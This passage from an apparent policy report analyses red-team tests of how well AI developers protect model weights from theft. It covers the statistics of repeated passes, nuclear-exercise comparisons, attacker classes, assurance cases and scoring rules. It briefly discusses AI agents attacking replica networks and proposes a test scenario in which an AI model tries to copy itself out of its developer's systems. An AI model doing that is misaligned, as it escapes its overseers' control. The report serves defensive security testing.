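To some extent this brings the verdict back under another name, and developers would still argue about whether an outcome had occurred. But they would be arguing about a short list of events that the referees can measure, such as how many gigabytes reached the red team. They could discuss everything else frankly without worrying that an admission might turn a pass into a fail.

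This only works if the list stays short. If it grew to include every serious weakness, the findings would become a long pass-fail test, and developers would have the same reasons to hide problems. The events on the list should also be ones the developer can't reasonably dismiss as minor, such as an intruder taking most of a frontier model. An intruder reading an employee's email might matter a great deal or hardly at all, so it belongs among the findings.

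The required response should protect the weights first, and any punishment should be a separate decision. This would lower the stakes only somewhat, because taking a model offline for repairs could cost a developer more than a fine. The government could reduce that cost by letting the developer choose how to close the attack route, as long as the repeat attack failed.

One group of officials should run the test, and another should decide whether a compulsory outcome occurred. Those who run the test need the developer's cooperation every day, for example to arrange logins and agree on safety limits, so they may be reluctant to make a ruling that damages the relationship. Those who make the ruling need the logs and the received data, but they don't need to take part in the replay, where defenders should be able to speak openly.

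Publishing the results would be harder than it is in finance. The Bank of England can report general themes from tests of 13 firms without identifying any of them. If a government tested four AI developers and reported that one had failed to protect its weights, journalists would soon try to identify it, and thieves would know where to look. The government could wait to publish until the developer had passed the repeat attack. It should also set a deadline for telling lawmakers in confidence, so that a developer can't keep a failure secret by never finishing the repair.

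## What a single pass shows statistically

A developer that has passed a test could still lose its weights in most attacks of the same kind. If a red team would succeed against it in half of attempts, the developer has an even chance of passing any one test. A single pass therefore does little to distinguish it from a developer that would stop 99 attacks in 100.

### The limit after a run of passes

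Let p be the chance that one attack succeeds. If the attacks are independent, the chance that the developer passes n tests in a row is:

chance of n passes = (1 − p)^n

By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the 95% upper limit. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

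upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The limit is the highest loss rate that remains plausible, not the best estimate of that rate. A developer that would lose nine attacks in ten would still pass one test in ten, which is too often for a single pass to rule out a loss rate that high.

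Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend estimating the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk by dividing three by the number of cases, if there are more than 30. For 59 tests this gives 5.1%, close to the exact figure. For one test it gives an impossible 300%, so a government with few results needs the full formula.

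It should also specify which confidence limit it uses. According to *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, a guide from the statistics software company GraphPad, the company's program normally leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side of a 95% interval. With no failures, only the upper side matters, so the "95%" limit is really a 97.5% limit. After ten passes, this upper limit on the failure rate would be 31%, compared with 26% for a true 95% limit.

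Showing that the chance of failure is below 10% takes 29 passes. If each test lasted 12 weeks, 29 in a row would take almost seven years. Even then, the result covers only one further attack. If an attacker can make m attempts, the limit on the chance that at least one succeeds is:

upper limit for m attempts = 1 − 0.05^(m/n)

After 29 passes, an attacker who tries 29 times could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. It would take 285 passes to bring the upper limit on the chance of success in ten attempts below 10%.

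A long test can partly replace many short ones. A 1996 *Conference Report* describes an experiment in which Tomas Olafson and Erland Jonsson of Chalmers University in Sweden had students try to break into a computer system. The times to a breach seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. In such a distribution, the chance of success in the next hour is the same however long the attackers have been trying. If this were true of weight theft, 12 weeks without a theft would support the claim that similar teams need at least four weeks on average (about a third of the time tested). That assumption is doubtful, because a team in its tenth week usually knows the network much better than it did in its first.

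Combining several limits can also make a developer look worse than the evidence suggests, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes for medical risks. Suppose a red team attacks each of four copies of the weights ten times and never succeeds. The limit for each copy is 26%. If the true risk for every copy were at that limit, the chance of losing at least one copy in the next round, with one attack on each, would be 70%. But the developer has already survived ten such rounds, so the correct limit for a round is also 26%.

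### Why security tests strain the assumptions

The formula assumes that every test attacks the same system. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that all security claims "have a lifetime" and hold only for a stated system and model of attack. A developer's network may change between tests without anyone at the developer deciding to change it. For example, the security company CrowdStrike sometimes updates its customers' software more than once a day (Dekker, *Uncertainty in security*, lecture at the University of Amsterdam, 2025). One faulty update in 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers.

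The developer will also repair whatever each test reveals. Good repairs mean that earlier results understate its current security, but a repair can also give attackers a new way in. Over seven years of testing, the developer would probably replace its models, much of its software and many of its staff, so the 29th pass would reflect very different people and systems from the first.

The tests also have to use the same kind of attack. If a red team tries stolen passwords in March and a bribed engineer in June, the developer has passed one test of each. The limit is then 95% for each kind of attack, not the 78% that two passes against the same kind would give. The government could still combine the results by defining p as the chance of failure against a scenario drawn at random from an agreed list, but a real thief would choose the most promising route.

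Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A team that lacks a crucial skill in its first test will probably lack it in its tenth. In the extreme case, where the first result determines all the others, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the limit stays at 95%. Defenders may also be more alert just after a test, while a real thief might arrive when they no longer expect an attack.

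### What one success proves

A red team that removes the weights has proved that a route existed, while one that fails has proved only that this attempt failed. Herley (2016) shows in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that this asymmetry affects all of computer security. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because that would mean observing that something will never happen. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't show that the password was safe.

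The same asymmetry applies to safeguards. A single successful attack can show that a set of safeguards is insufficient, but no observation can show that a particular safeguard is unnecessary, because that would take a system known to be secure without it. New attacks can therefore justify adding safeguards, but a lack of attacks never justifies removing one. Dekker worries that safeguards accumulate as a result and points out that NIST's cybersecurity framework has grown from 400 controls to about 1,200.

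A pass also doesn't show which safeguards stopped the red team. Herley compares backup defences to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. If the team never gets past the login page, the test provides no evidence about the encryption behind it.

Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. A government can similarly base its pass criterion on a question that a test can settle, such as whether one team, starting with an ordinary employee's login, removes 100 gigabytes within 12 weeks. The answer supports a much narrower claim than "criminal gangs can't steal these weights", which no number of passes could establish.

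Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* went further and criticised security researchers for relying on claims that nobody could refute. Spring, Moore and Pym's *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) replied that this view of science is out of date. Biologists and sociologists mostly build explanations from experiments, case studies and knowledge of how things work rather than by refuting logical statements, and security researchers can do the same.

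That reply is persuasive about how to gather evidence, and it supports judging a red-team result together with design reviews and other tests. But the asymmetry remains, because even when good explanations make a theft seem very unlikely, a single pass can't prove that the weights are secure in the way a single theft proves they aren't.

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, accepts that nobody can guarantee the absence of flaws. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers had proved that it kept information confidential, but the Spectre attack later broke that guarantee by measuring tiny differences in how long processor operations took, which the proof didn't cover. Böhme recommends treating each successful attack as a counterexample and using it to correct both the system and the method that was supposed to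 protect it. For an AI developer, that would mean closing the red team's route and finding out why earlier reviews missed it.

### What the NRC's record supports

The NRC has far more results than any government could soon have for AI developers, yet they leave a lot of uncertainty about the underlying rate of ineffective exercises. In 2025, two of its 33 exercises were ineffective, a rate of 6.1%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 20.2%. If the underlying rate were 0.7%, there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more ineffective exercises in 33, and if it were 20.2%, there would be the same chance of two or fewer.

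Counting the one marginal exercise as a loss would change the interval to 1.9%–24.3%. Having only 33 exercises therefore creates much more uncertainty than the choice of scoring rule does.

Even this interval is too narrow if exercises at the same plant tend to end the same way, as they might when the guards follow the same defence plan. The NRC inspected 18 sites, and the interval describes them as a group rather than any one of them. The two losses could have come from 18 equally good sites with occasional bad luck, or from one site that always loses and 17 that never do. If a plant won both of its exercises, that record alone gives an upper limit of 78% on its chance of losing. The group figure of 6.1% is a reasonable starting point for that plant only if it resembles the others.

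There are few AI developers, and they may differ more from each other than reactors do. If four of them each passed one test, no developer could count that as four passes of its own.

Trends are also hard to detect when failures are rare. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, an average of one a year. If the true average stayed at one, about 26% of years would still have two or more. If it doubled to two, about 41% of years would have one or none. The commissioners want prompt action on significant declines in performance, but a real decline could easily go unnoticed for a year or two if judged by the annual count.

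### One exercise or two

The number of exercises per inspection has been falling for years. The NRC had already cut the number from three to two when it proposed a further cut to one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC’s Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants are Again under Attack*. That cut took effect in January 2026, when the NRC began running one exercise itself and observing another run by the plant.

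In February, the NRC's staff asked to go back to two exercises per inspection. They argued that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only a narrow line of attack. It may also give too much weight to the unrealistic parts of a simulation. A second exercise would provide a fallback if the first went wrong, and the mock attackers and their equipment would already be on site. The staff estimated that a second exercise would add about 32 hours of inspectors' time to an inspection that would otherwise take 112 to 176.

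Some in the industry called the proposal a regression that would increase oversight, though some preferred two exercises in one visit over two separate inspections. On 2 April the NRC's commissioners kept one exercise per inspection, "consistent with current practice", and kept the inspection of a plant-run exercise. They gave no further reasons in their decision.

By the formula alone, the second exercise lowers the limit only from 95% to 78%. It is more useful for exposing a weak plant. If the attackers would win 30% of the time, one exercise has a 30% chance of revealing the weakness and two have a 51% chance.

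The staff's main argument is variety, which the formula doesn't measure. Repeating the same attack tightens the limit for one route, while a different attack gives some information about another. Two or three tests can't produce a tight limit anyway, so a government testing an AI developer should probably vary the attack.

### How earlier evidence changes the value of a pass

A government rarely knows nothing about a developer before the test. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with a new result. In a simplified example, a developer is either strong, and loses its weights in 5% of such tests, or weak, and loses them in 60%. A strong developer therefore passes 95% of the time and a weak one 40%. If the government thinks beforehand that the two are equally likely, then after a pass:

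chance it is strong = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 70%

A review of the developer's design could change the starting figure.

| Evidence before the test | Chance it is strong before | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review found serious problems | 20% | 37% | 2% |
| No review | 50% | 70% | 8% |
| Review found a sound design | 80% | 90% | 25% |

A developer that passed after a poor review is still more likely to be weak than strong. The table also shows again that a fail changes the estimate more than a pass does. Without a review, a pass raises the chance that the developer is strong by 20 percentage points, and a fail lowers it by 42.

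The strength of the red team matters just as much. Suppose a mediocre team would beat a weak developer only 5% of the time and a strong one 1% of the time. Nearly every developer would pass, so a pass would raise the chance that a developer is strong from 50% to just 51%. A team that beat weak developers 95% of the time and strong ones 5% would raise it to 95%. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists expects exercises run by nuclear plants themselves to be stage-managed. If he is right, passing them would provide almost no evidence of security, however many times a plant did it.

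The government can check the red team's skill by first having it attack a practice network with realistic flaws. If the team finds few of them, its failure to steal the weights in the real test is only weak evidence that they are well protected.

Tests of single components can supply some of the earlier evidence, because they are easy to repeat. If testers try 200 different ways to exceed an egress limit and none works, the upper limit on the chance that another such attempt would work is about 1.5%. This figure does not cover other kinds of theft, such as carrying out a drive.

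Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, show how tests and design evidence can work together. *The HACMS program* recounts how the researcher John Regehr used random tests to find 325 bugs in various compilers. One of them, CompCert, had a mathematical proof that much of it was correct, and about six years of processor time spent testing it produced no case in which it generated wrong code. The proof made that clean record much more convincing because it gave an explanation other than luck. But the tests found other bugs in CompCert, in areas where the proof had relied on assumptions. A design review of an AI developer should likewise raise confidence only in the parts it examined.

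The starting figures are judgements, and officials and developers will disagree about them. Assuming nothing doesn't quite avoid the problem, because two standard ways of expressing ignorance, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give different average chances of failure after a single pass (33% and 25%). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to use all the available information. A government could follow this advice by publishing results for several starting figures, as in the table. It should also use different people for the review and the attack, because the same people may overlook the same flaw twice, and the pass would then add less evidence than the calculation implies.

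### Can AI agents supply the missing trials?

AI agents could make hundreds of attacks affordable. The government could build a replica of the developer's network, have an agent attack it, restore the replica to its original state and start again. This satisfies the assumption that the system doesn't change between attacks better than any live test can. After 1,000 passes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's success rate would be 0.3%.

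Repeating a test makes the result depend less on luck. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in three of ten runs, so a single run would probably have failed.

Repeated runs of one model differ because its output is partly random, so 1,000 runs can count as 1,000 independent trials of that model, with those tools, against that replica. The 0.3% limit is then correct, but it doesn't extend to other attackers. If the model lacks the technique needed to exploit a flaw, all 1,000 runs may fail even though a different model would succeed immediately.

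Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range, shows how large this difference can be. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and a thousand more failed runs would have made the network look extremely secure, but GPT-6 Astra would still have broken in.

For a claim about attackers in general, it is safer to count attackers than runs. If five models each make 1,000 unsuccessful runs, the sample contains five attackers, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of attackers who would succeed is 45%. Even five may be an overcount, since models trained on similar data probably share some gaps. Human teams would add more variety.

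A replica also omits any machine the developer doesn't know about, such as a forgotten server with an old password. The developer's security staff can't respond to 1,000 attacks as if each were the first. The government could run the attacks without defenders, but then it wouldn't learn whether anyone would stop an attacker from copying the weights in time.

These limitations matter less when an agent succeeds. A single human team would probably miss a route that works in only one run out of 200, but 1,000 runs would find it more than 99% of the time. The red team could then try the route on the real network, with a stand-in for the weights, to check that the flaw isn't specific to the replica. If it works there, the hundreds of failed runs offer little reassurance, because a thief who learns of the route can go straight to it.

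## From one scenario to a claim about a named attacker

A developer could pass every test and still lose its weights to a real attacker, because the red team may not have resembled that attacker. Suppose ten people imitating a criminal gang spend 12 weeks attacking a developer and never get the weights. Before the government concludes that criminal gangs would fail too, it needs evidence on three more points.

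| What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The scenario uses the methods that gangs would use | Gangs bribe employees, but the red team attacked only the network |
| The red team has as much skill, time and access as a gang | A gang has bought a secret software flaw that the red team lacked |
| The routes the red team didn't try are no weaker than the ones it did | A partner company holds another copy of the weights behind worse defences |

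If any of these is false, a gang could succeed where the red team failed, however often the government repeats the test with the same team.

JD.Army, the red team of the Chinese online retailer JD.com, describes a similar difficulty in its own exercises. If the attackers fail to breach the core system, they may have been weak or the defenders strong, and JD.Army found no mature industry method for telling which. It developed its own scoring framework, drawing on existing methods for rating software flaws.

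### The routes nobody tried

Merkle, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, calls the set of all possible scenarios the "attack scenario space". An exercise tests one or a few of them. For weight theft, the set is very large. RAND listed 38 attack methods in 2024 and noted in a later study of research ideas that real campaigns typically combine several methods from different categories. There are 50,616 ways to arrange three of the 38 in order (38 × 37 × 36). Most would not make sense as attacks, but even if only 1% did, there would be about 500.

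A failed attack's value as evidence about other routes depends partly on who chose the route. If the team could attack anywhere and chose a supplier after studying the whole developer, it presumably thought the supplier was the weakest point, so its failure is some evidence that the other routes are at least as strong. If the government assigned the route in advance, the failure is much weaker evidence about the others.

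Even a team with a free choice may avoid the weakest route for reasons that wouldn't stop a thief. In its rules for testing financial firms, the European Commission expects testers to respect legal and ethical boundaries. A red team therefore can't blackmail an engineer, although extortion is on RAND's list of attack methods.

### Comparing resources

RAND defines its five classes of attacker by the people, time and money available for one operation, along with what the attacker already has. A rough way to compare them with a red team is to count person-years:

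person-years = number of people × weeks worked ÷ 52

The European Commission requires the attack phase of a threat-led penetration test to last at least 12 weeks. An external red team must have at least a manager and two testers. The table compares this minimum, and a larger team of ten, with the definitions that RAND reprinted in 2026.

| Attacker or team | People | Time | Budget | Person-years |
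|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 0.01 |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 0.1 |
| Smallest EU red team | 3 | 12 weeks | Varies | 0.7 |
| Ten-person red team | 10 | 12 weeks | Varies | 2.3 |
| OC3 (outside group) | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | 5 |
| OC4 | 100 | One year | Up to $10 million | 100 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | 2,000 |

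The last column assumes that "several" days, weeks and months mean three working days, five weeks and six months, and that "years" means two years. These are guesses, but reasonable alternatives wouldn't change the overall pattern. A ten-person team would need ten years to do as much work as an OC4 operation and 200 years to do as much as an OC5 operation. Thiergart and colleagues use the same OC5 figures in their draft standard for SL5.

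Person-years are a crude measure. A thousand people won't break into a network a thousand times faster than one person, so the count may exaggerate the advantage of a large operation. The count also leaves out what attackers have before they start. An OC3 group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks. An OC4 operation can draw on state resources such as legal cover and communications interception, and an OC5 operation has expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND points out that states reuse their tools, so one more attack costs much less than developing the capability. So a contractor with $10 million couldn't buy what an intelligence agency can do with the same budget.

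A realistic test can match OC1 and OC2, and it can come close to an OC3 group if the testers are good enough. However, the testers may have to split their time between several scenarios. EU tests require at least three, and the red team may run them one after another. In a 12-week test with three scenarios, each would then get about four weeks, or 0.8 person-years from a team of ten.

OC3 also includes insiders, who have little money and few tools but extensive access. A red team can imitate one cheaply if the developer provides an engineer's login and permissions. RAND puts insiders and outside groups in the same class because stopping them takes a comparable investment. The necessary safeguards only partly overlap, however, so a government needs at least one scenario for each to make a claim about OC3.

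At OC4 and OC5, a test can cover only some of what attackers might do. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods probably infeasible for OC3 and below but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A red team could try some of these, but RAND assumes that states also have methods that security specialists don't know about yet.

Government agencies could imitate a named attacker more closely than contractors can. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only government has the authorities and capabilities needed to defend AI at SL5, and the same is probably true of imitating the attackers. But an agency that used a secret software flaw in a test would risk revealing it, so it might hold back its best tools.

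### How nuclear agencies grade scenarios

Two developers that each pass one test may have faced very different attackers. US nuclear agencies have a similar problem when they compare exercises, and the Department of Energy addresses it with the Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix. The matrix scores each scenario by the attackers' capabilities, and the department sets a maximum score. According to the NRC, the department's assessors choose scenarios from a catalogue for each site. Analysts at the site write the scenarios, and a federal security official approves them.

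A joint working group of the nuclear weapons agency, the Defense Department and the NRC recommended that the NRC adopt its own version. The NRC staff plan to follow this advice by capping the attackers' capabilities in one exercise. Intelligence would help select the most probable capabilities, such as particular weapons or tactics.

In tests of AI developers, for example, the government might assign points to four capabilities and cap each scenario at seven points.

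| Capability | Points |
|---|---|
| An ordinary employee's login | 2 |
| Physical entry to a data centre | 3 |
| A secret software flaw | 4 |
| A corrupt engineer | 4 |

The red team could have any two of these except the flaw and the engineer, which add up to eight. It could not have three, because any three add up to at least nine.

The main benefit of the score is that it makes results easier to compare. "Passed a seven-point scenario" is more informative than "passed", and a developer can't claim an improvement just because this year's red team had less help. The score also makes it harder for either side to change the difficulty unnoticed. The comparison still depends on how well the points are assigned, since two scenarios with the same score may be very different for a particular developer.

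The drawback is that no single exercise tests the full threat. Suppose a thief needs both the corrupt engineer to approve a large transfer and the software flaw to switch off the egress limit. The developer could pass every permitted scenario and still lose its weights to an attacker with both capabilities, which OC4 attackers might well have.

The NRC staff described this drawback as a matter of perception, but it is real if the cap is below the full threat. US law requires the exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the staff maintain that the exercises still will. The staff also want scenarios to be "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". That may be a fair way to examine guards, but it sets the difficulty partly by what the defenders can handle, so a pass is weaker evidence about what the attacker can do.

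The NRC's method was still unsettled in the spring. The industry association NEI had intended to propose one in February, but the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed meeting on 24 March about a submission that was still "planned". *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) reports that NRC staff and NEI also discussed changes the industry had recommended to the design basis threat itself. Any change to this official definition of the attacker would change what "this plant can defeat the design basis threat" means, even if the plant's guards and fences stayed the same.

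When testing AI developers, the government could keep the scores but drop the cap. It could run most tests at a standard score, so that it can compare the results, and occasionally run one with every capability on the list. Most developers might fail that test, but the government would learn which combinations of capabilities are dangerous.

### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Whether a claim is true can also depend on the definition of the attacker. In late 2025, a critic accused Anthropic of violating its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. Much of the argument was about the meaning of the word "insider".

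The policy required models that needed its "ASL-3" security standard to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal their weights. The attackers in scope included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. A May 2025 update excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

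The critic pointed out that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an executive at one of them ordered a corporate espionage team to steal the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines. The critic thought an attempt was unlikely but argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams without exempting those at its suppliers.

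An Anthropic employee replied that the May update put this threat out of scope. On that reading, "insider" includes people at other companies who have authorised access. The critic had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the exemption covered 50 to 100 people on the ordinary reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on the company's. The employee disputed the larger number and later explained that "sophisticated insider" was supposed to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, not just to the machines. The employee wasn't sure why the policy used the broader wording.

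The policy therefore had at least three possible meanings.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Does the promise cover an espionage team at a cloud company? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff who can reach the systems that process weights | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights | Yes, unless the team includes or recruits such a person |
| Anyone, at any company, who can reach the systems that process weights | No, if the team can reach the machines |

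The same defences could satisfy the promise under the last reading but not the first. The employee's clarification supports the middle reading. If "insider" includes people at other companies, that reading covers more attackers than the policy's literal wording does.

The participants also disagreed about the facts. Anthropic's deputy security chief said the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Another participant argued that Amazon's hardware gives its staff no way to read customers' data, and cited an outside review that found no gaps. The critic replied that a competent team with unlimited physical access could still get the weights. A red team could help settle this by trying to extract a stand-in model from a cloud company's server. But if it succeeded, Anthropic and the critic could still disagree about whether Anthropic had broken its promise.

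The employee offered to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy and added that putting an attacker out of scope didn't mean the company would ignore a theft. Both responses are reasonable, but a government can avoid much of this trouble by listing borderline attackers before a test and recording whether the claim covers each one. Examples include a cloud company's technician, a former employee and a contractor with a temporary login.

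### Ways to support a broader claim

A test should use several scenarios, and it matters who chooses them. In EU tests, an outside intelligence company studies the firm and proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods. The leader of the firm's control team then selects at least three, with advice from the intelligence company, the testers and the authority's test managers. The authority must approve the intelligence company's report, which includes the selected scenarios. The firm has less freedom than if it wrote its own test, but it could still favor scenarios it expects to survive. For a claim about a named class of attacker, an outside body should make the final choice and publish its reasons after the test.

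The EU rules also allow one scenario based on a possible future threat rather than current intelligence. This could be useful for AI developers because their attackers' tools change quickly. One candidate is a scenario in which an AI model tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider.

In an assumed-breach test, the red team starts inside the network, as if an earlier stage of the attack had already succeeded. The control team might give it an ordinary employee's login on the first day. Unlike a leg-up, which the red team gets only if it is stuck, this help is planned from the start. The red team can then spend all 12 weeks on the defences closer to the weights. The resulting claim doesn't depend on whether the team was good enough to break in, but it covers only what happens after someone has broken in.

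The government can apply the same idea to capabilities that a red team can't lawfully or practically acquire. It gives the team the result of using the capability, and the team carries out the rest of the attack.

| What a real attacker might do | Why the red team can't | What the government could grant |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail an engineer | It is illegal | An engineer who knows about the test and follows the team's orders |
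| Use a secret software flaw | The team has none, or an agency won't reveal one | Control of a server, as if the flaw had worked |
| Tamper with hardware at a supplier | It could take years | A machine with a harmless test device already inside |
| Watch the network for years | The test lasts 12 weeks | A full map of the network and a list of who can approve transfers |

These grants let a ten-person team test defences that only a much larger operation could otherwise reach. If the team still failed, that would be better evidence about OC4 attackers than if it had failed without help. That evidence might even cover methods nobody has thought of yet, as long as they produce a result that the government granted, because a server under hostile control is equally dangerous whichever unknown flaw the attacker used.

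The grants have to be realistic, though. The test will reveal little if the government grants control of every server, because the developer will fail, or of one server with no connection to the weights, because the developer will pass. A grant can also remove a chance to stop the attack, since real blackmail might fail or lead the engineer to report it. That makes the test harder for the developer than the real attack, so a pass is more convincing and a fail less so.

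No set of scenarios will cover every attack route, so a broad claim also needs other evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. The government could use one to support the claim that a criminal gang of about ten people would probably fail to remove 100 gigabytes of readable weights.

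| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The list of copies is complete | Searches of servers, laptops and partners' systems | A copy in a place nobody searched |
| Gangs rarely reach a listed copy | Red-team attacks from outside; design review | A gang has tools that the team lacked |
| Gangs that reach a copy can't remove enough of it | Repeated attempts to remove a stand-in from the weight server | An exit that nobody tested |
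| A bribed employee can't defeat these protections | Insider scenarios; records of who has access | Two employees work together |

A gang has to reach the weights and then remove them, so strong evidence about the defences against one step can make up for weaker evidence about the other, but only if the same attack doesn't defeat both. Other evidence can't make up for an incomplete list of copies. If the list omits a laptop that holds the whole model, the rest of the argument may be about the wrong machines.

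The format makes gaps easier to see, but it doesn't improve the evidence. A developer that writes its own case will look for reasons to believe it. The government could ask a second group to look for flaws in the written argument, then have the red team test the claim with the weakest support.

### What a pass can support

A government can report that testers did not steal the weights, or predict that a real attacker would not, but the prediction requires much more evidence. Bodeau and Graubart's *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary* offers a vocabulary for claims about how defensive decisions affect attackers' behaviour. A government would benefit from a similar vocabulary, since stopping an attacker, delaying one and making one choose another route are different results.

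The wordings below run from weakest to strongest. The first three report results, and the others are predictions.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "A ten-person team that started with an employee's login did not remove 100 GB of readable weights in 12 weeks." | One valid test and a full log of what the team tried |
| "Red teams did not remove 100 GB in any of three scenarios that an outside body chose." | Three valid tests and the reasons for choosing those scenarios |
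| "The teams also failed when they had control of a server near the weights and the help of one engineer." | Further tests with those capabilities granted |
| "A criminal gang of about ten people with no inside help would probably fail." | Repeated tests by teams of comparable skill, and evidence that untested routes are no weaker |
| "The developer can likely stop OC3 attackers." | The same evidence for insiders and for each of the other attackers in the class |
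| "The developer can likely stop most OC4 operations." | A full assurance case, in which tests with granted capabilities are only one part |
| "The developer could plausibly stop most OC5 operations." | Specialists' judgement, informed by secret intelligence; a realistic test could undermine this claim but not confirm it |

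## Combining the criteria into one decision rule

An exercise can pass under one criterion and fail under another, so a government that wants a single result needs a rule for combining the criteria. No government is known to have adopted such a rule for model weights. The exercise below and the rule at the end of this section are invented for illustration.

### One exercise under every criterion

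A red team spends 12 weeks imitating a criminal gang. It gets into the developer's office network in the second week with a stolen password, then makes no progress for three weeks. The control team gives it a leg-up, an administrator's login. The red team uses that login to reach the weight store in week eight, where it can read a 2-terabyte stand-in file, the same size as the real weights.

The red team copies the file out at a steady rate, without compressing it. Staff notice five hours after the transfer starts and cut the connection two hours later, when the red team has received 300 gigabytes, or 15% of the file. The red team also tries to alter the file and fails.

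| Criterion | The developer fails if | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The team reaches the weight store | It did, after a leg-up | Fail |
| Reading | The team can read the weights unencrypted | It could | Fail |
| Volume | More than 10% of the file (200 GB) leaves | 15% left | Fail |
| Complete copy | The whole file leaves | 15% left | Pass |
| Time | Copying continues for more than eight hours | It stopped after seven | Pass |
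| Tampering | The team can write to the weights | It couldn't | Pass |
| Stages | No pass mark | Four of five completed, with help | No verdict |

Even the number of stages completed depends on the definition of the last stage. The team completed four stages if the last one requires removing the whole file, but all five if it requires crossing the volume limit.

Two of the three passes are fragile. The developer passed the complete-copy criterion partly because the team didn't compress the weights. Compressed to 2.13 bits per parameter, a complete copy would have taken up about 270 gigabytes, which is less than the team removed.

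The pass on time is weaker still. The team copied about 43 gigabytes an hour, so it crossed the 200-gigabyte limit after four hours and 40 minutes, 20 minutes before anyone noticed. At that rate, it could have copied 343 gigabytes in the eight hours allowed. Meeting the time limit ensures that the data limit is also met only if data can't leave faster than 25 gigabytes an hour (200 ÷ 8), or about 56 megabits a second. On a connection of one gigabit a second, the team would have copied the whole file in about four and a half hours, and the developer would still have met the time limit because the copying would have ended within eight hours.

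### Any failure, a weighted total, or a few fatal conditions

Under the strictest rule, a developer fails the test if it fails any criterion. Passing the other criteria then cannot offset a theft, but most of the criteria become redundant. A team that removes the whole file has also reached the weights, read them and exceeded the volume limit, so the access criterion alone determines the verdict on theft.

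A single pass-fail verdict can obscure a much more serious failure in a series of routine ones. Suppose a developer fails three years in a row because the red team reaches the weight store but removes no weights. If the team removes the entire model in the fourth year, the verdict is still "fail".

A weighted total gives the developer points for each criterion it passes:

total = sum of (points available × share earned)

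For example, the government might give 50 of 100 points to theft (10 for access, 10 for reading, 20 for volume and 10 for the complete copy) and 25 each to time and tampering. It would leave out a stage score, which would count the same events again. The developer in the exercise would earn 10 + 25 + 25 = 60 points and, with a pass mark of 50, would pass despite losing 300 gigabytes.

If the testers had copied out the whole file in four and a half hours, the developer would still have passed with a score of 50, all from time and tampering. Rewriting the time criterion so that a finished copy doesn't count as "stopped" would fix that case, but the developer would still pass in the case where it lost 300 gigabytes.

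The underlying problem is arithmetic. A developer that fails on one criterion can still earn all the other points, so that failure is certain to be fatal only if:

points for the criterion > 100 − pass mark

If the criteria share 100 points and the pass mark is 50, a criterion is fatal, meaning that failing it alone fails the test, only if it is worth more than 50 points. Only one criterion can be worth that much. Having three fatal criteria requires a pass mark above 66.7. At a pass mark of 80, each would need to be worth more than 20 points. The government could get the same result more openly by listing the fatal conditions.

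A tiered rule can combine the criteria into one decision. A few conditions fail the developer outright, and everything else affects only the grade or the list of findings. The version below also has a middle tier for losses between 1% and 10% of the weight file, the range that RAND's design advice suggests. A developer in that tier has to close the route the attackers used and withstand a repeat attack before it can pass.

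| Outcome | Any failure fails | Weighted total, pass mark 50 | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team reaches the store but can't read or copy the weights | Fail | 90: pass | Pass |
| 190 GB leaves within eight hours | Fail | 80: pass | Repair and repeat |
| 300 GB leaves in seven hours (the exercise) | Fail | 60: pass | Fail |
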